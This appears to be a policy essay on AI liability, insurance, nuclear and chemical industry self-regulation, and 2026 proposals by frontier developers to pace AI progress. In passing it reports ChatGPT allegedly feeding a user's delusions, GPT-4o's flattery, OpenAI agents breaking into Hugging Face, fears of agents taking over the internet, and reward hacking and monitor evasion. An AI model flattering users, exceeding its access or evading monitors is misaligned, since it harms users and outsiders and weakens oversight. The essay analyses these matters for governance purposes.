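In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. Adams's estate is also suing the company, in a different court.

In April 2026, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the son's case should not go ahead alongside the mother's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused a user's suicide and whether it caused another person's death are not necessarily the same question. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame for either death.

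The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, raises the second question on a larger scale. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account for planning gun violence eight months earlier. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the police, and the user opened another.

Seven victims' families sued OpenAI in April, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's safety investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI strongly denies that public relations influenced the decision.

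OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the original seven cases, saying a Canadian court would be more suitable. It has also argued that it should not have a therapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are also suing OpenAI. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product. The second point matters because American law often holds the seller of a defective product liable even if the seller was careful. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs amended their claims and that in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them.

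| Harm | Who suffered it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users | OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the launch finished |
| Suicides and mental health crises among young people using Character.AI | Users | The company announced a ban on minors a year after Garcia sued and agreed to settle after 15 months |
| Shootings at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University | Outsiders | OpenAI was still contesting the claims in November 2026 |

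The pattern fits the idea that markets and courts punish harm to buyers faster than harm to outsiders, but it is far from conclusive. The first Tumbler Ridge suits were only seven months old in November, and OpenAI is also contesting claims by its own users.

Unlike users, outsiders cannot switch to another chatbot, and if they sue, they usually have to show that the developer owed a duty to a stranger and is responsible for a crime that somebody else chose to commit. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have better evidence than most because OpenAI had flagged the account. Using such flags as evidence could discourage developers from monitoring their users, since a company that never looks for threats leaves less proof that it ignored one. Courts could prevent that by treating a failure to monitor as negligence too.

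Markets fail to discourage some harms to buyers as well as to outsiders, because some users enjoy flattery or companionship that harms them and may reward it for months.

State lawsuits could fill part of the gap, because a state can act when the victims are hard to identify or have each lost too little to sue. The October 2026 complaints cite OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa included a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. If Iowa wins, a court will have held a developer liable for risks it created before selling anything.

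### What insurers can and cannot price

Insurance could reward care before anybody is hurt. An insurer that charges careless developers more gives them a reason to improve, much as a lower premium encourages a factory to install sprinklers. But the insurer has to estimate the risk, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months and courts haven't decided who is liable.

AI can also be hard to insure because many businesses may suffer losses at the same time. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims and set aside roughly $100 million. If they all rely on the same model and the risk comes from a single fault in it, the insurer will probably pay nothing for many years and then owe $10 billion in one year. The average yearly loss is the same, but few insurers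 could survive that year.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI. A business without cover has to bear the loss itself, which gives it more reason to choose a reliable model. But it has no insurer checking its precautions, and it may be unable to pay an outsider who is injured.

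### When a company cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which quotes the court filing. The company hopes to sell its platform and will close it if it can't.

Character.AI would have been in trouble even without any lawsuits, so its bankruptcy doesn't clearly show the market removing a company because its product had hurt people. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, an average of $7 million a month, more than its total revenue in its best month.

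A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so one with little money may skip a precaution that a richer company would take. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million judgment from 10 to 5 percent. It saves a company with $1 billion an average of $5 million, so that company pays for it. A company with only $20 million can lose at most that amount, so the precaution saves it an average of $1 million. That company does better financially by skipping the precaution, even though the danger to victims is the same.

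OpenAI and Anthropic are worth far more than Character.AI ever was, and they could probably pay for harm to hundreds of people. Lawsuits therefore give them a real incentive to prevent harm on that scale, if the victims can win. A disaster on the scale of a pandemic, though, would do more damage than even they could pay for, which puts them in the same position as the company with $20 million.

The money available to victims can also shrink before they win. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology. Disney also offered jobs to 66 of the company's employees, and Business Today puts their expected pay and retention bonuses at $180 million over three years. If the hiring goes ahead, Disney will spend nine times as much on the staff as on the licence, and creditors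 have no claim on the staff's future pay. Garcia had also sued Google, which could afford a settlement even if Character.AI could not. People harmed by a small developer without a rich partner would have nobody else to sue.

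## Nuclear power and chemicals: two industries that policed themselves

An insurer can charge careless companies more only if it can tell which ones are careless. In 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute, which they still pay for, that inspects and grades their plants. Their insurer reads the reports, which help it identify careless operators. Chemical companies started their own safety programme about ten years later, but until 2005 they did not have to get outside checks on whether they were following it.

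### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter set up a panel, and on its recommendation the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) (Claims Journal, 2010). No law required the operators to join, and they fund it themselves.

Nuclear operators had good reason to watch one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, can shut them down, and another accident might have turned the public against all of them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that the 27 members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) recognised how much each one's actions affected the rest. Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, points to the Price-Anderson Act, which requires the other operators to contribute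 if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

Suppose carelessness at one plant adds a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost every operator $1 billion. The other 26 operators would together lose an average of $260 million a year, so they would gladly pay for a team of inspectors to prevent that.

INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other operators. The teams watch people at work and compare what they see with standards that the industry helps to write, although INPO has the final say. They then present their findings to the company's chief executive in person, and INPO gives the plant a grade, with 5 as the lowest. INPO keeps its reports confidential. But chief executives sit on its board, and all of the industry's chief executives attend their annual conference, according to a 2011 presentation at CSIS, a Washington think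 tank. An executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face the others.

Bad grades can also cost money. In a presentation at CISAC, a Stanford security research centre, former INPO head James Ellis listed insurance rates among the organisation's ways of holding operators to account. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO now also monitors plants between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a system that collects data on equipment, power output and incidents, and lets operators compare their plants with the rest of the industry.

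### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric, was a test of whether INPO could discipline a member that ignored it. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), a senior executive of the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found that performance was declining |
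| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO raised the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO lowered the grade to 5 again |
| January 1988 | INPO asked the company to show its criticisms to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

INPO had identified the underlying problem early. After the 1984 inspection, it told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later, Pate wrote to him that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". Pate sent another letter because the company's managers had been so defensive, and he met its top two executives privately in April 1986. The NRC gave similar warnings that year.

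None of this stopped operators from sleeping on duty. Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when that achieved nothing they told the NRC, which closed the plant. People interviewed afterwards described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep and another when only one person was there while the reactors were running. Operators had also played video games and held rubber-band fights.

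A government agency, acting on a tip from contractors, stopped the danger more than two years after INPO's first warning. INPO had recognised a bad working culture but did not know how bad the behaviour had become, and operators can easily behave well while inspectors are in the room.

INPO pressed harder once the plant was closed. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that any improvements were unlikely to last, because the company's approach to running its plants had not changed. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised. Pate pointed out in a letter in January 1988 that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable.

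Pate asked for the letter to go to outsiders who could put pressure on the company. The company's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, already received every INPO evaluation as a condition of cover. The co-owners were losing money while the plant stood idle, and the NRC could keep it closed. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but that senior management accepted full responsibility. He and the chief executive both left in 1988.

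INPO therefore had considerable power over a member already in trouble with the government, but much less over one still running. It was also reluctant to involve the NRC. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, count only two occasions on which INPO had chosen to share its assessment with the agency. Secrecy encourages operators to speak frankly to inspectors, but it also lets a stubborn company ignore bad grades for years.

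### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

The standard account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. It describes a transformation in how operators ran their plants and attributes much of it to what Rees calls communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry enforce shared standards on one another. King and Lenox summarise the conditions that Rees thinks helped. The industry had few companies, government regulation reduced competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish anyone who cheated. Peach Bottom fits this account well, since INPO got its way only after the NRC had intervened.

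*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island in 1979.

An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009 that radiation from a commercial plant had not injured any member of the public in more than 50 years. But that period includes Three Mile Island and the two decades before it, so the claim is not evidence that INPO improved anything.

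The absence of accidents is more informative. About 100 reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of having none in that period would be about 1 percent. At 1 in 10,000 it would be 64 percent, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be 96 percent. The record therefore makes an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 very unlikely but hardly helps to choose between the two lower risks.

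It is also hard to separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's. Both worked on safety after 1979, and since every operator joined INPO, researchers have no non-members for comparison. In the 1990s, Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* criticized the NRC for not yet having verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made. If the NRC was that slow, INPO may deserve more of the credit, but operators may also not have made some of those improvements.

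### The chemical industry's answer to Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's already poor reputation worsened. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's carelessness hurt careful companies too.

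The chemical industry's main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to take part. Six codes listed more than 100 practices for preventing pollution and accidents, protecting workers, transporting chemicals safely and dealing with neighbours.

The codes required procedures but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each decided what to reduce and by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored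 the codes, but it never did.

### Members did not pollute less

American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, which publishes the figures. Researchers can therefore compare companies that joined Responsible Care with companies that did not.

King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 covering 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They then worked out how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size and type, and measured how far each factory's pollution was above or below that figure.

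Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were more likely to join. Once the programme began, members cleaned up more slowly than comparable non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year on this measure. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it did no good.

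They also compared how quickly total emissions fell before and after 1990. The yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by only 2 for members. One explanation they offer is that the programme led campaigners to concentrate on companies that had not joined.

Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may differ from non-members in ways that the data do not record. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this weakness in the research by using reasons for joining that were unconnected with a plant's own pollution. For example, if regulators in New Jersey force a company to clean up a plant there, joining costs the company less because it already has to reduce some pollution. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes more likely to be in the programme, for a reason unrelated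 to how much that plant pollutes. To estimate the effect of joining, they also used companies' membership of the association before the programme existed.

The data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset about four years of reductions.

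The direction of this result is more certain than its size. If the company in the example moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the extra pollution there to Responsible Care. An earlier version of the paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered fewer plants, measured pollution relative to the number of employees. It found no average reduction, and only some of its tests showed an increase, of 7 to 9 percent. But neither version found the improvement the programme was supposed to bring.

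### Why joining changed so little

Companies got most of the benefits of Responsible Care just by joining. After an accident, a member could point to the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, whether or not it had changed anything. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, because it made good and bad companies look alike. Dirty companies needed this protection most, which is probably part of why they joined.

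Members' plants also received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency, and those inspections may have been more lenient, according to Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018). Members were still about as likely to be inspected overall, because accidents and complaints also lead to inspections.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what members were doing. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58 percent responded and that only 17 percent of those answered every question, which comes to about 19 plants. The association added reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the campaign group repeated the calls in 1998,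 only a quarter of the plants would or could provide the information.

The association also had a cheaper way to reach its goal than reducing pollution. Chemical companies were trying to protect their reputation, and changing what the public believed could be enough to do that, whereas fishermen who overfish a lake run out of fish regardless of what the public believes.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

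The programme seems to have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same 14 years and counted accidents that killed at least one worker or sent three to hospital. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent.

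That figure is hard to believe. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, so the estimate relies on a statistical model of how many accidents members would have had if they had not joined. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the model predicts 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants without the programme. But it also predicts 6.7 accidents of the types that the programme's codes were meant to prevent, which is impossible because those accidents should already be counted in the 4.3.

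A simpler method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a fall of almost 30 percent.

If the benefit was real, companies' incentives can explain the difference between accidents and pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention, and workers want to help. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment and mostly benefits people outside the plant. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that chief executives of leading companies put pressure on laggards at regional meetings. That pressure apparently worked where companies already had something to gain. AI developers have a similar incentive to do safety work that also makes a model easier to sell.

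### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by independent auditors every three years. King, one of the programme's best-known critics, writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful schemes often use outsiders to check compliance. According to a federal report he cites, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

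But the change had no measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' emissions with non-members' at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect from certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found the same for accidents at 1,136 plants. Such studies can miss a small effect, especially on accidents, which are rare.

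The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. A company had to show that it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and that it was making progress (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, an earlier draft). It did not have to reach any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass. AI companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, who could have the same problem because the accord sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

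The programme may also have had little left to add. By 2002 the law already required 75 percent of the activities in the original codes, up from 13 percent in 1988. Even before considering certification, that could explain why Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in members' accidents between 1995 and 2010. Either the early benefit had faded or the rest of the industry had caught up.

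The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have reduced their sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39 percent since 2017. But these figures include no comparison with non-members, whose pollution was also falling when researchers last compared the two groups.

### Why one scheme had more force

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care before 2005) |
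|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 27 members, covering every utility with a nuclear plant | Up to about 180 association members, in an industry of some 1,500 companies |
| Effect of one company's accident on the rest | Possible shutdowns, shared liability and public hostility | Mainly damage to the industry's reputation |
| Who saw how members behaved | INPO's inspectors, the insurer and the NRC | Mostly the members themselves, though the government published emissions |
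| Who could punish a member | Other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | The association, which never expelled anyone |
| Regulator behind the scheme | One agency that could close a plant | Several agencies that enforced the law but not the codes |

These differences tend to reinforce one another. With only 27 companies, inspectors can visit them all, and every chief executive knows which plants are doing badly. An accident at any of them could also ruin the rest, so they are willing to pay for thorough inspections. A medium-sized chemical company had little to gain by exposing one competitor among 1,500, and many of those competitors did not belong to the association.

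The differences occur together, so two cases cannot show which matters most. The later history of Responsible Care shows that adding outside auditors was not enough on its own. Peach Bottom suggests that good inspections are not enough either, since INPO saw the problem but could not make the company fix it.

After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig caused a huge oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission on the spill, told reporters that the commission might recommend a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal reports that he wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

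### Where AI differs

In some ways the frontier AI industry is more like nuclear power than chemicals. It has few companies, and a disaster at one of them would probably bring restrictions on all. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from Oxford, argues that industry bodies were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power and could help with AI too. It mentions the Frontier Model Forum as an early example. But the forum shares information and publishes guidance, whereas INPO sends inspectors and gives grades.

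The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI development is competition. For most of INPO's early history, a nuclear utility sold electricity in its own region at prices that state regulators approved. A company in Georgia lost no customers when one in Illinois ran its plant better, so it could lend its engineers as inspectors and share what it had learned. It also wasn't racing other utilities to be first. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its unreleased models would give away its most valuable secrets. An INPO for AI would need inspectors who do not work for any developer, and they would be hard to recruit because the developers employ so many of the experts.

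Many American nuclear plants have sold electricity in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and INPO has survived. But these plants compete on price rather than racing to be first. A plant that has an accident or an unplanned shutdown also sells less electricity, so safety and profit often go together.

New nuclear companies may provide a better comparison. Several startups want to build new types of reactor, and they face pressure from investors and competitors. TerraPower was the first advanced reactor company to join INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. Developments Today's *Safety concerns grow around nuclear startups* reports that only one of nine startups had joined. Some may think it too early to join because they have no plant to inspect. But a self-regulation scheme for AI would have to win over companies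 like these, which are young, in a hurry and not used to treating a rival's accident as their own problem.

Inspectors of AI developers would also have less evidence to judge by. Nuclear operators run similar reactors for decades, so INPO knows what a well-run plant looks like and can compare dozens of them. AI developers change their models every few months, and there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Without one, inspectors could easily end up like the auditors of Responsible Care, confirming that a company has procedures without knowing whether they work.

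A national regulator can act on a bad report only within its own country. The NRC could close Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, but had no power over the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which exploded in 1986. Nuclear operators responded to that accident by founding a worldwide association that also arranges inspections, but no world regulator can enforce its findings. An American scheme for AI would likewise lack a regulator with power over foreign developers, who would compete directly with the companies it restrained.

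Published model weights are a further difficulty. If inspectors find a dangerous fault in a reactor, the operator can switch it off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and neither the developer nor a government can recall every copy. Inspectors would therefore have to find any dangerous fault before publication.

Some proposals for AI would put the government behind an industry body. A RAND report on AI security describes several possible schemes, including an industry consortium that certifies companies and a government programme that enforces standards on developers of high-risk models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.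 Brokers fund that authority, and it oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency.

Finance is not obviously a better model than nuclear power. In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, written just a few years after the 2008 financial crisis, Taylor and Wolak (2012) count the difference between the two industries' recent safety records among their most striking findings. But brokers compete for the same customers, as AI developers do, and they cannot trade with the American public while ignoring their regulator. A developer that wanted American customers might have to accept similar supervision even if it was based abroad.

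## The developers' call for common limits

Other AI executives besides Hassabis also asked for supervision in 2026. From July onwards, employees and leaders of several frontier developers called for limits that would slow all the developers together. The employees argued that a company can hardly slow down while its rivals keep going, which was much like the reason Anthropic had given for dropping its promise to pause.

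### What they proposed

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first 1,134 signers included chief executives and chief scientists, and Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the signers' complaint of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and adds that they wanted the means for a future slowdown, not an immediate one.

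On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

His plan had three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly the same access as employees. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would try to bring China and other authoritarian states into the agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

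On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- A government agency or an approved outsider would test and audit models, and the authorities could block those with unacceptable risks.
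- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities could stop the training or use of a model that fell short.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, another of its founders. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

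| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, and others if governments require it | Evaluators would check and report |
| Amodei's five principles | Every developer at or near the frontier | Government, with power to block a model |
| OpenAI's common limits | Developers that adopt them | Each developer |

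### What should the limit measure?

OpenAI's proposed yardstick, from its chief scientist, Pachocki, is pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Companies would agree on a series of ever lower loss levels. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would commit not to go below the next level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

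Developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of chips, so a limit on computing power, the more familiar measure, gets looser every year. A limit on loss would account for these improvements.

Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed the idea but thinks loss alone would make a poor limit. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index of general ability:

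| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would combine several measures, including a model's ability after training, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up research.

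According to Kaplan's figures, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed compulsory testing for models above some threshold of computing power. If Congress had set that threshold at 10^26, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been exempt from testing.

Both companies published their loss curves, which help rivals judge each company's progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that OpenAI hesitated to publish them for this reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can see each other's progress. But each company measured its own models, and a published curve can't reveal a stronger model that a company has kept secret.

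### Why the call supports the claim, and why only weakly

People who run AI companies are well placed to describe the competitive pressure they feel. Some of their admissions are also awkward for them. When the head of an AI company writes that the industry is moving too fast for safety work to keep up, anyone who later sues the company can use that statement against it.

However, Amodei thinks competition can also make developers more careful. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in that practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". A market could plausibly reward safety this way, although applicants also have a reason to flatter a company they want to join. It should work best for practices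 that take little time or money, because a rival can copy those without falling behind.

The call is weaker evidence than it looks because the companies might profit from the rules they ask for. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. Suppose a new law required testing, audits and legal work that cost each company $50 million a year. That would be 0.25% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion, but about 83% for a startup that brings in $60 million.

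David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that he regards their wish to be exempt from competition law as an electoral manoeuvre and a pretext for building a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects more broadly in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks Amodei has worried about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who would control it, and that regulation aimed at companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut others out.

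Zuckerberg rejects the premise, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument is reasonable for harm to customers, but it does not cover harm to third parties, such as Hugging Face or the people living near a shooter.

Self-interest and real fear can also go together. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms in a crowded race would all gain if something stopped them, so they would have a selfish reason to want rules that also made everyone safer. The government was already intervening without a settled procedure. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company in that position might prefer published rules because it could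 plan around them.

### Checking the two readings

Companies' motives are hard to observe, but the two readings predict different behaviour.

| | If developers mainly fear a disaster | If they mainly want protection from competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | They support strict rules that restrict their own models | They support rules that cost newcomers more |
| Binding themselves first | They adopt most of a rule before it becomes law | They wait, or adopt a much milder version |
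| Slowing alone | They sometimes do it at a real cost | They do it only if rivals must do the same |

Anthropic's lobbying mostly fits the first reading. It supported the California, New York and Illinois laws. In June 2025, when Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei opposed the plan as "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In his November essay, he proposed letting states go further than federal law in most areas and keeping companies liable for carelessness even when they had complied with regulations. A company seeking a comfortable deal with regulators would normally want the opposite. However, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken two of the state bills it now cites in its favour.

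OpenAI's record is more mixed. In September Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supported four California bills, and acknowledged that it had not endorsed some of them before. He wants federal rules to cover only a handful of rich laboratories and to exempt startups. The exemption would spare startups the cost of compliance, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Sacks's charge. But OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would bind the company rather loosely. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the government evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

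Even an exemption for startups would not fully answer Le Pogam. A startup that caught up with the leaders would have to meet every requirement at once, just as it began to threaten them. But a waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would be a poor way to protect the leading company, which would have to wait while the one behind it caught up.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted part of what they proposed. Both let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received an employee's full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic is also trying out its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

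Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days is far short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughable and considers a scenario with six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six of the proposed legal waits would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, since researchers could keep working with older models. One would expect this gap from a company that fears falling behind if it goes first, but also from one that never meant to sacrifice much.

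### What Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic also put off its next model. It had planned to begin pretraining in November but moved the start to January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could work on security and alignment first. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

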